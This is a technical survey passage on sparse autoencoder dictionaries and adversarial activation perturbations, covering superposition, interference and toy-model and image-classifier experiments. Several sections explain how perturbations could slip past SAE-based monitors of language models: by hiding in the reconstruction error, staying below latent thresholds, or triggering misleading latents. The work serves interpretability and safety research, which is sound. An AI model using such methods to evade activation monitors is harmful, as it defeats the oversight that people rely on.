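# Adversarial Activation Perturbations and the Limits of Sparse Dictionaries

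## What a dictionary explains, and what "outside" can mean

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers stand for. One of their main tools is the sparse dictionary, a large collection of directions learned from examples of the network's internal lists. Each list the network produces in normal use is close to a sum of a few of these directions. When the directions match things a person can name, such as French text or a hostile tone, the sum also describes what the network represents at that moment.

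The sum never matches the original list exactly, and the leftover matters when using dictionaries for safety, for instance to raise an alarm if a language model represents a harmful request. An attacker can search for small changes, called adversarial perturbations, that alter the model's behaviour. Such a change might sit in the leftover, where no dictionary entry registers it. It might also show up in the dictionary, but in odd combinations of entries or under the wrong names. Only experiments can settle which happens, but they first need a definition of "outside the dictionary", because under the most obvious one almost nothing is outside.

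### Activations, features and superposition

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) or one position in an image. It is a vector $x$ with $d$ entries. In transformers, the design behind current language models, much dictionary research looks at the *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Its individual entries are no more special than any other direction in the space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows why using word embeddings, which share this property. If you apply a random invertible linear map to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow, the model computes exactly what it did before, although every entry now means something else. Anyone looking for meaning in such a vector therefore has to look at directions rather than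 single entries.

The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that the directions are there to find. A *feature* is a property that the network represents, and under the hypothesis each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, so that

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i ,$$

where $f_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present. On any one input most of the $f_i$ are zero. The features may be complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from features to activation, has to be linear.

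A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. In *superposition*, a network uses this extra room to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because the features' directions overlap, one feature causes a spurious reading in another, which is called *interference*. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two on-off features stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is on, a negative $h$ means that the second is on, and the reading fails only when both are on and cancel to zero. If each feature is independently on with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, which becomes negligible for rare features. But no linear readout of $h$ recovers more than half the variance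 of either feature, however rare they are. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls such cases *nonlinear* superposition, as opposed to linear superposition, where a linear decoder is enough.

The number of features a layer can store depends heavily on how they are read out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: activations are sums of feature directions, and an inner product with a fixed probe vector recovers each feature's value to within a small error. With $k$ features active at a time and an unrestricted decoder, the first claim alone requires a number of dimensions roughly proportional to $k$. Adding the second claim raises the requirement to roughly $k^2$, up to logarithmic factors. An activation can therefore be a sum of feature directions even when linear probes can't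 recover the features' values accurately.

### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody hands researchers the feature directions of a trained network, so they estimate them. The usual instrument is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, which consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together on a large sample of activations. In the notation of Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, slightly shortened, the two maps are

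$$z(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The vector $z$ has $m$ entries, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and almost all of them are zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary. Each entry of the dictionary is a *latent*, a deliberately neutral word: whether a latent matches a feature that the network uses is the thing one hopes to establish, so the name should not presuppose it. Training minimises

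$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + S(z),$$

a squared reconstruction error plus a term $S$ that penalises using many latents.

The variants differ in the activation function $\sigma$ and in $S$. Early SAEs used a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ on the sum of the latents' sizes. That penalty has a side effect, because it shrinks every latent, including those that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid it with the *TopK* function, which keeps the $k$ largest entries, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty at all. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use *JumpReLU* instead:

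$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad S(z) = \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0 ,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero latents and each latent learns its own threshold $\theta$. Their reasoning is that a latent's raw score, before $\sigma$, is often slightly positive even when its feature is absent. A ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias removes them but also makes every genuine reading too small, whereas a threshold screens out the weak scores and leaves the strong ones alone. For an attacker the threshold has an obvious use, since a change that keeps a score below it leaves no trace in that latent.

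Several quantities describe how well an SAE does. The number of latents active on an activation is its *L0*, which researchers usually average over a dataset. The *reconstruction error* is the vector $e(x) = x - \hat{x}(x)$. The *fraction of variance unexplained* compares the size of that error with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}(x)\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2} .$$

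Engels and colleagues call the unexplained variance *dark matter*, and there is a good deal of it even on ordinary text.

A large reconstruction error may mean that the dictionary lacks a suitable direction, or that it contains the directions needed but the encoder picked others. The encoder computes a score for each direction with a linear map, then applies a simple function to each score or keeps only the largest. Finding the best sparse sum for a given activation is generally harder and calls for an iterative search. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear readout does not significantly raise the number of features it can access.

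### Why the linear span is the wrong boundary

In linear algebra, "outside" would naturally mean outside the dictionary's span, which is the set of all weighted sums of its directions. For an SAE, the span is normally the whole space, so no perturbation lies outside it. *Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) notes in passing that any $d$ linearly independent directions can represent every $d$-dimensional vector exactly, and an SAE has many times $d$ latents. The same problem arises beyond SAEs. Shi and colleagues describe work on "Jacobian-lens" vectors, which are directions built from a model's sensitivity to its own activations. These vectors also outnumber the dimensions and can span the full space, so that work defines its region of interest through sparse sums with nonnegative weights.

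Sparsity restricts which vectors the dictionary can produce. The vectors that at most $k$ latents can produce form a collection of flat pieces, one for each choice of $k$ latents, each with at most $k$ dimensions. There are very many pieces, but their total volume is zero, just as any finite number of lines drawn on a sheet of paper covers none of its area. Exact membership is therefore not a useful criterion here either, because almost every activation fails it, including ordinary ones, so the criterion has to be based on approximation.

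Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018), in *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation*, worked out how large a dictionary must be for sums of $k$ entries to come within a relative error $\varepsilon$ of *every* vector. The required number of entries per dimension grows like

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/k - 1} .$$

That is far out of reach at the sizes used in practice. The SAE that *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses for the language model Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 latents in 4,096 dimensions, or 16 per dimension. Suppose that 50 are active at once, as in the Llama dictionaries that Engels and colleagues study. By Mulayoff and Michaeli's lower bound, the dictionary would need more than $10^{38}$ latents per dimension to bring every vector within a relative error of 0.3, or 9% of its squared length. For random vectors, an asymptotic formula in Jeong and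 Kim puts the best achievable average squared error near $m^{-2k/(d-k)}$ of the squared length, where $m$ is the number of latents, $k$ the number active and $d$ the number of dimensions. With the sizes above, about 76% of a random vector's squared length would stay unexplained on average, even if an ideal search chose the 50 latents and their weights.

SAEs do much better than this on the activations they were trained on, but only because those activations are far from random. Training places the flat pieces where the data lie. A perturbation that moves an activation towards other data may keep it close to these pieces, but one that moves it elsewhere may not. An activation can be more or less "outside", depending on the dictionary, the encoder and the level of sparsity.

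Good reconstruction doesn't prove understanding either. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches $d$, and that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation with a single latent by tiling the space, without capturing any structure. Such a dictionary would be useless even though no activation would lie outside it.

### Three things that can happen to a perturbation

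Let $\delta$ be a vector added to an activation $x$, so that the SAE receives $x + \delta$ instead of $x$. We distinguish three outcomes.

The perturbation may stay in the reconstruction error, in which case the latents hardly change and $e(x + \delta)$ contains almost all of $\delta$. A monitor (a detector that raises an alarm based on activations or features) would not detect the perturbation if it used only the latents, but it might if it also tracked the error.

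The perturbation may instead spread over many latents, or over latents that rarely fire on normal data. The reconstruction then follows the perturbation fairly well, but the description becomes long or strange. L0 can rise as a result in an SAE with a threshold, but it is fixed in a TopK SAE, where the sign would be an unusual selection of latents.

The encoder may also represent the perturbation with a few ordinary latents whose usual meaning is misleading. Reconstruction error and L0 both look normal. For example, a latent labelled "cooking" is active while the model does something unrelated to cooking. This is the most difficult case for a monitor because no measure of fit detects it.

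These outcomes often occur together. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports that off-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data) need more latents to describe them and often leave a larger error, which combines the first two outcomes.

The misleading reading may sound like the least likely of the three, since it requires a good reconstruction with the wrong meaning. A result in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how little a good reconstruction guarantees. Take activations that all lie along a single direction $v$, and pick any direction $u$ perpendicular to it. The two latents

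$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

add up to a multiple of $v$, because their $u$ parts cancel, so a TopK SAE can rebuild every such activation from the pair with zero error. This works for any angle $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, which makes infinitely many perfect SAEs. Near 90 degrees both latents point almost entirely along $u$ or against it, a direction the data never use. Someone else could build the same thing with a different perpendicular direction, and the active latents of the two dictionaries would have almost nothing in common. Both reconstructions are perfect, and at most one can be right about what the network represents. The construction is artificial, and real activations vary in many directions at once, which constrains the solutions. Still, it rules out the inference from "small error" to "correct labels".

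### Error share, and a worked example

The first outcome is the easiest to measure. Define the *error share* of a perturbation as the squared length of the change it causes in the reconstruction error, divided by its own squared length:

$$\text{error share}(\delta; x) = \frac{\lVert e(x+\delta) - e(x) \rVert_2^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2} .$$

Subtracting $e(x)$ matters. The activation already had some error before anyone touched it, and the perturbation should not be charged for that.

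A two-dimensional dictionary is small enough to compute by hand. This example has three latents with directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.866)$ and $(-0.5, -0.866)$. Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement to illustrate superposition, and Elhage and colleagues saw such triangles emerge in trained toy models. Each latent's raw score is the inner product of the activation with its direction, all biases are zero, and the JumpReLU threshold is 0.2. The starting activation, $(1, 0)$, has scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the first latent is active and the reconstruction is exact.

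| Push | New activation | Raw scores | Active latents | Reconstruction | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.15) | (1, 0.15) | 1, −0.37, −0.63 | first, at 1 | (1, 0) | 100% |
| (−1.2, 0.9) | (−0.2, 0.9) | −0.2, 0.88, −0.68 | second, at 0.88 | (−0.44, 0.76) | 3% |
| (−0.5, 0.866) | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | first and second, at 0.5 each | (0.25, 0.43) | 25% |

The push of $(0, 0.15)$ changes no latent, so all of it goes into the error. If a later layer were sensitive to the vertical coordinate, this push could alter behaviour without changing any latent. The dictionary can express the pushed point $(1, 0.15)$ exactly, as 1.087 times the first latent plus 0.173 times the second. The encoder fails to find that sum because the active first latent lowers the second latent's score by 0.5. An upward push of about 0.23 from the origin would switch the second latent on, but from $(1,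 0)$ it takes about 0.81, so interference makes the blind zone three and a half times as wide.

The push of $(-1.2, 0.9)$ switches the reading cleanly from the first latent to the second, and only 3% of the push ends up as error, so the SAE has accounted for it by the standard of reconstruction. If the model now behaves as it does when the second property is really present, the SAE has described the change correctly. If the model does something unrelated, the second latent's label is misleading. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so only a test of behaviour can distinguish them.

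The last push has an error share of 25%, even though it adds only one full unit of the second latent. The two active latents interfere by lowering each other's scores by half, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. The dictionary can therefore leave a good part of a push unexplained even when the push exactly follows one of the dictionary's directions.

The error share can also exceed 100%, despite its name. An activation of $(0.19, 0)$ lies below the threshold, so the dictionary explains none of it. A push of $(0.02, 0)$ switches on the first latent and removes the whole error. The error has then changed by 0.19 in response to a push of 0.02, which gives an error share of about 9,000%. Values far above 100% are a sign that a latent switches on or off nearby.

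An error share is hard to interpret without a control perturbation. If a push is small enough to leave the same $k$ latents active, the reconstruction responds linearly, and its response can use at most $k$ of the $d$ dimensions. Averaged over random directions, the error share is then at least $1 - k/d$, whatever the encoder's weights. With 50 active latents in 4,096 dimensions, this floor is 98.8%. An error share of 99% for an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the dictionary misses adversarial perturbations in particular, because a small random push would give a similar share. An attack with a share of 80% would be unusually visible to the dictionary. The comparison should use pushes of equal length at the same activation, and its result can depend heavily on the choice of control.

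### Pushing an activation versus changing an input

So far $\delta$ could be any vector, and someone with access to a model's internals can add any vector to an activation. A person typing into a chatbot can only choose the input, so the perturbation at each layer and position is the difference between the activations of the altered input and those of the original.

For language models the gap between the two is provable. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, start from the fact that prompts are strings of discrete tokens. There are only countably many prompts, and finitely many if the context length is limited, so they reach only countably many points in a continuous space. *Steering* adds a fixed direction to activations to push a model towards some behaviour. Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and the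 natural activation of some other prompt as a function of the model's parameters. For models with smooth activation functions this function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. They show that it is not zero everywhere, so with probability one no prompt reproduces the steered activation. The result covers steering vectors computed as the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts, as practitioners often do. An attacker could pick a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

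The theorem concerns exact equality. It leaves open whether some prompt comes *close* to a steered activation, and it does not cover rounding in quantised models. For an SAE, closeness matters more than exact equality because, away from the thresholds, two nearby activations switch on the same latents and leave nearly the same error. A prompt that only approximated a successful perturbation could therefore reproduce most of its effect on how the dictionary decomposes the activation.

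A direct push at every position of a layer can reproduce any change that an input makes to that layer's activations. So if no direct push up to a certain length gets past a monitor there, no input whose effect at that layer stays within that length does either. A successful direct push shows that the dictionary has a blind spot, but not that any prompt or image can reach it. That is already serious for a model whose weights are public, since anyone can edit its activations. If users can reach the model only through text, an attacker still has to find an input that exploits the blind spot.

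## Theory and toy models: how attacks can exploit overlapping features

Whether an input can exploit a blind spot depends on how small changes to it add up inside the network. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. A pixel change too slight for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier mistake a truck for a car. Researchers have studied these *adversarial examples* for more than a decade and still disagree about their cause. One candidate is superposition. If features share directions, an attacker may be able to activate one feature by changing many others, and a dictionary of those directions may then record something quite different from what the attacker did.

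### How interference adds up

Take an activation $x = \sum_i f_i w_i$ whose feature directions $w_i$ all have length 1. The simplest way to read feature $j$ is to take the inner product with its direction:

$$w_j \cdot x = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j) .$$

The first term is the value we want. The sum is the interference from every other feature that happens to be on.

On ordinary data, the interference between features stays small because few features are on and their contributions partly cancel. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016, with either sign. If 50 features are on at strength 1, the total interference is typically around $\sqrt{50}/64$, or 0.11, which a modest threshold removes.

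An attacker can choose features whose interference adds up instead of cancelling. Among tens of thousands of features, thousands overlap positively with the target, by about 0.0125 on average. Raising 10,000 of these by only 0.01 each adds about 1.25 to the target's reading, which is more than the feature would contribute if it were present. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that a network's learned biases suppress interference only while the total stays bounded, and that an attacker can coordinate the interference terms to overwhelm those biases. They compare this with compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, where the guarantees hold with high probability under random conditions but do not cover adversarial ones. The error can also compound, because a false reading in one layer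 becomes an input to the next.

### A hundred small nudges

A small example shows what a dictionary makes of such an attack. Let $t$ be a target latent's direction, and let a hundred other latents have directions

$$d_i = 0.1\,t + \sqrt{0.99}\;u_i ,$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular to $t$ and to each other. Each of the hundred overlaps the target by 0.1, and any two of them overlap by only 0.01. The encoder works as in the earlier three-latent example, again with a threshold of 0.2, and the activation starts at zero.

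The attacker adds 0.05 along each of the hundred directions and leaves the target's own direction alone. The total push is

$$\delta = 0.05 \sum_{i=1}^{100} d_i \approx 0.5\,t + 0.05 \sum_{i=1}^{100} u_i .$$

The target's score is now 0.5, well above the threshold. Each of the hundred other latents scores about 0.1, half from its own nudge and half from its slight overlaps with the other 99, so none of them switches on. The SAE therefore shows one ordinary active latent, the target, even though the attacker nudged only the other hundred. The SAE's reconstruction is $0.5\,t$. The squared length of the push is about 0.50, of which 0.25 lies along the target and the rest remains in the reconstruction error, so the error share is just under 50%.

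The outcome depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.05, all 101 latents would switch on, and the reconstruction would overshoot because each latent would add the shared component along $t$ again. The error share would be about 250%. A trained encoder could learn to correct for some of this double counting, but the description would still be very long.

Someone who can edit activations directly, as the researcher Stanislav Fort has done in attacks on language models, gains nothing from this indirect push. A push straight along $t$ gives the same score of 0.5 with a length of 0.5 instead of 0.71. Interference helps the attacker when the limit applies to the input. Suppose each latent corresponds to one input coordinate, and no coordinate may change by more than 0.05, much as image attacks often cap the change to each pixel. Changing only the target's own coordinate raises its score by 0.05,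 while changing all 101 coordinates raises it by 0.55, eleven times as much.

### Interventions in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested this mechanism in a small network that compresses a list of features and then restores it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b) .$$

Without superposition, the row of $W^\top W$ that computes the first feature is $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$. With superposition it looks more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$, and each $\epsilon$ lets an attacker change the first feature by perturbing an unrelated one. Among attacks of a given length, the one that changes a feature's linear score the most is a multiple of that feature's row.

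Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks of up to 10% of the average input's length. Using gradients to search for attacks worked badly on very sparse data, because the ReLUs output zero about 99% of the time and passed no gradient back. So they computed the best attack on each feature directly and used whichever did the most harm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training the network on attacked inputs, called *adversarial training*, reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. They hesitated to say how much of this carries over to practical networks.

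Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment by testing both whether superposition makes networks more vulnerable and whether training against attacks reduces superposition. Their networks represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. To vary superposition, they trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity, since a network stores more features when the features are sparser. Vulnerability to a standard gradient attack rose with superposition but dipped where the features formed opposed pairs, perhaps because activating one feature in such a pair only pushes the other's score below zero, where the ReLU removes it. They then trained robust networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks. When Gorton and Lewis compared one network of each kind closely, the ordinary one had twice the average interference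 of the robust one. Many robust networks also withstood attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) built a dataset with 30 strong features, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, including two at which ordinary training dropped none. The design almost forces this result. At the highest sparsity level, the attack budget is nearly 1, about five times the largest value a weak feature can take. An attack of that size can easily overwhelm any weak feature, and dropping the weak features adds little to the loss because their values are small and the loss squares the errors.

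### Predicting the attack from the geometry

If interference guides attacks, it should be possible to predict an attack from the feature directions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task to test this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and a network with a narrow middle layer has to find the class with the largest total, which is the correct label. Because the rule is explicit, they could recompute the correct label after every attack and count only attacks that changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

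The network computes $h = W_e x$ and then a score $w_c \cdot h$ for each class $c$. An attacker wants to turn class $a$ into class $b$ with a perturbation $\delta$ no longer than $\varepsilon$. The perturbation changes the margin between the two scores by

$$(w_b - w_a)^\top W_e\, \delta = g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = W_e^\top (w_b - w_a) .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g \cdot \delta$ is at most $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert$, and it reaches that value only when $\delta$ points along $g$. This proves the paper's first proposition, that the optimal perturbation is proportional to $W_e^\top(w_b - w_a)$. In the trained networks, the encoder's directions nearly match the $w_c$, so the attack changes the evidence for any class $c$ in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_b - w_a)$. When the class directions overlap, the optimal attack therefore also changes the evidence for classes other than $a$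 and $b$, which it would not do if the directions were perpendicular.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks found by *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes repeated steps up the gradient of the loss while staying within the budget. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and PGD attacks was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was 0.00. Adding a ReLU to the output did not change the results in the two larger settings. An attack that only estimates gradients reached 0.86 and 0.79 in those settings.

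These numbers are weaker evidence for superposition than they appear. The proposition holds for any linear network, whether or not its features overlap, and a method that follows gradients should find the answer. The interventions provide stronger evidence. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With the layer fixed at two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. When one class's direction was forced to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not affect the evidence for that class.

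The same geometry explains why an attack on one network often works on another. If the second network's feature directions are a rotated copy of the first's, the inner products are the same, and so are the optimal attacks. Correlations in the data determine how similarly the networks arrange their features. Networks trained on independent features arranged them differently each time, and 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the features raised the rate to 33%. When the features had a cyclic pattern of correlations, which forces every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

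### The same test on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. For each attack, they measured how strongly the pixel change pushed towards each class and compared this with the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the correlation. On CIFAR-10, which has ten image classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 to 100 dimensions. An attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and strengthened "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

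Some of this correlation follows from the set-up. In two dimensions, any shift that favours the target over the original class must point within 90 degrees of the direction from the original to the target, so its side effects on other classes can't vary much. But the trend persisted without an inserted layer. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions carrying most of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

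Another result limits how much the output layer can explain. Widening the CIFAR-10 bottleneck from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability therefore isn't simply a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%. But the result also means removing most of the interference they measured gave almost no protection. The remaining vulnerability could come from overlap in earlier layers or from something else. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

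### Does a lower SAE error mean less superposition?

Researchers can't adjust superposition in a full-sized network or count its features directly, so they use SAEs to gauge how much superposition it has. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes. At the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations first, so a change of scale can't explain the result. They argue that superposition makes reconstruction harder because there are more features to represent and more overlaps between them, and they could not think of a change other than reduced superposition that would produce the same result.

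A language model shows a similar, smaller effect. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on a billion tokens, with and without attacks on its token embeddings. Attacks then raised the loss by 0.36 nats in the model trained with them (the robust model) and by 1.64 nats in the ordinary one. SAEs with 12,288 latents, about 32 of them active per token, had a mean squared error of 1.1293 on the robust model, 2.65% lower than the 1.1601 on the ordinary one. This gap was well outside the variation between three training runs, and normalising the activations widened it to about 12%. When the task was to work out which of two people receives something, 26% fewer latents were active in the robust model.

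Elimadi's own cross-check suggests a possible explanation for this result other than less superposition. The variance of the robust model's activations falls off faster from the largest direction to the smallest, so fewer directions carry most of it. Any compression method does better on such data, whether or not the features overlap less. Having fewer effective dimensions may even crowd the features together, as happened when Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay.

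Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use SAEs differently and get a less tidy answer. They work out each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation over a dataset, and define the number of *effective features* as

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

If 1,000 latents have equal shares, $F$ is 1,000, and a layer of 500 neurons holds two effective features per neuron. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the known amount of superposition. Across several kinds of image classifier, adversarial training sometimes raised $F$ while making the network more robust. $F$ rose when the task was easy for the network's size and fell when the task was hard or the network was small. Robustness therefore doesn't always come from reducing superposition.

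The two measures are different, since a network can spread its activity over more latents and still be easier to reconstruct. Lower SAE error means that a sparse dictionary can compress the activations more easily. Less superposition is a plausible explanation for this in ResNet18, but the GPT-2 result is small and has at least one other good explanation.

### Attacks as dense mixtures

Features don't have to overlap for small changes to add up. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analysed data of the form

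$$x = Mz + \xi ,$$

where the columns of $M$ are mutually perpendicular features, $z$ has about $k$ nonzero entries out of $d$, and $\xi$ is noise. The label depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of $z$. They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network on such data produces many neurons that look roughly like

$$w \approx M_j + \Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right) \sum_{i \neq j} w_i^\star M_i ,$$

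where $w_i^\star$ is feature $i$'s weight in the labelling rule and $\Theta(k/d)$ means a constant times $k/d$. The neuron detects feature $j$, but it has also picked up a trace of every other feature, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a *dense mixture*.

With 10,000 features, 27 active at a time, and the constants set to 1, each feature in the mixture has a weight of 0.0027. A typical input of length 1 contains only 27 features with varying signs, so the mixture adds about 0.0027 to the neuron's reading. A push of length 1 along the mixture adds 0.27, a hundred times as much. Normal data almost never point that way, so the flaw doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy.

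Gradient descent creates the mixture. Every feature is slightly correlated with the label, so each training step adds a little of all of them to each neuron, and training on clean inputs doesn't remove it. The proof holds with unlimited training data, so overfitting isn't the cause. The direction of the mixture depends on the labelling rule, not on the network's random starting weights, which gives a second explanation for why attacks transfer. Adversarial training removes the mixtures with only a small change to each neuron, and in this setting it provably makes the network robust.

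Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same pattern in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They rebuilt attack perturbations as sparse sums of the filters learned by an adversarially trained network. Perturbations that fooled an ordinary network needed more filters than those that fooled a robust one, as the theory predicts. To make the comparison fair, Allen-Zhu and Li first checked that the filters could express the perturbations. The fit was almost perfect, with a regression error below 0.00005 for AlexNet, an early image classifier, and below $10^{-9}$ for a ResNet.

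So these attacks lay almost entirely within the span of the robust features, but they used unusually many of them. The near-perfect fit is not very surprising, because a large set of filters, like an SAE's latents, can span nearly anything, so the number of features used is more informative. That finding may not carry over to SAEs, though, because these attacks were perturbations of images described by a network's filters, while SAE latents describe activations.

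### Explanations that don't need superposition

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data. Images contain faint patterns that predict the correct label, but people don't notice them and small perturbations can destroy or reverse them. A classifier trained for accuracy will use these patterns. In one experiment, they altered images so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the wrong class the network had been made to see. A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled images classified ordinary ones correctly. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes, which would be odd if they only exploited accidents of one network's geometry.

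Gorton and Lewis reply that the attacks contain interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in their own right, so a new network can still learn from them. Stevinson and colleagues add that a feature's fragility depends on how the network stores it. The same feature may be robust if its direction is perpendicular to those that matter for the decision, and fragile if they overlap. The two accounts are compatible, since the data may contain faint patterns and superposition may determine which of them an attacker can exploit most easily. They still disagree about whether the perturbation contains something the network was right to learn, or only a spurious reading.

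High-dimensional geometry offers a more general explanation, which both papers acknowledge. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 3,072 dimensions (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image) and a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, the distance from a typical point to the nearest mistake is at most about 4% of the sphere's radius, however the mistakes are arranged. Mistakes are farthest from other points when they form a single spherical cap, and in high dimensions even a cap with 1% of the area is close to most points. This argument doesn't involve features. Real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so the calculation can't give distances for a real classifier, but it shows that a low error rate alone doesn't guarantee that mistakes are far away.

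### What each account predicts for a dictionary

These explanations lead to different expectations for an SAE at the layer where the perturbation has its first effect.

| Account | Contents of the perturbation | Expected result in an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Many small nudges that add up on one target | A misleading label, because the target's latent comes on without its property. The nudges themselves go into the error, or into many latents if the threshold is low |
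| Dense mixtures | A trace of nearly every feature | Almost all error with a high threshold, an extremely long description with a low one |
| Non-robust patterns | Faint properties that the network has good reason to use | Good reconstruction, but misleading labels if people named the latents after what they could see. Error if the dictionary left out weak features |
| High-dimensional geometry | Whatever leads to a nearby mistake | No specific prediction. By default, mostly error, like a random push of the same length |

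The dense-mixture entry follows from the numbers above. A perturbation of length 0.3, spread evenly over 10,000 features, changes each by 0.003, while a feature that is present has a value of about 0.19, so any sensible threshold would filter out these changes.

Calling a latent "misleading" also needs care when interference activates it. Later layers that read the same direction will behave as if the labeled property were present. The label therefore misdescribes the input but still predicts the network's behavior, which matters more for many monitors. With non-robust patterns, the latent may accurately reflect both the input and the network's behavior, and the only mistake is in the label a person gave it.

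These accounts should be easiest to tell apart in earlier layers. By the last few layers, a successful attack has already changed the network's answer, so latents for the wrong class should be active under every account.

Gorton and Lewis counted active latents in ResNet18 on 100,000 images per condition. At the last of the network's four stages, clean images activated 126 latents on average and images attacked with PGD activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. At the first stage, the ratio was 1.3. A simpler attack that takes a single gradient step activated 1.3 times as many latents as clean images at the first stage, but only 1.02 times as many at the last. The PGD figures fit the second outcome, a long and unusual description, which is compatible with both interference and dense mixtures. But unfamiliar inputs in general tend to need more latents, and Gorton and Lewis had no random-noise control,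 so the increase may not be specific to attacks. Stevinson and colleagues included such a control in a preliminary SAE experiment on the image encoder CLIP, which is covered with the other studies of attacked inputs.

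## Measurements on ordinary text: what dictionaries leave unexplained

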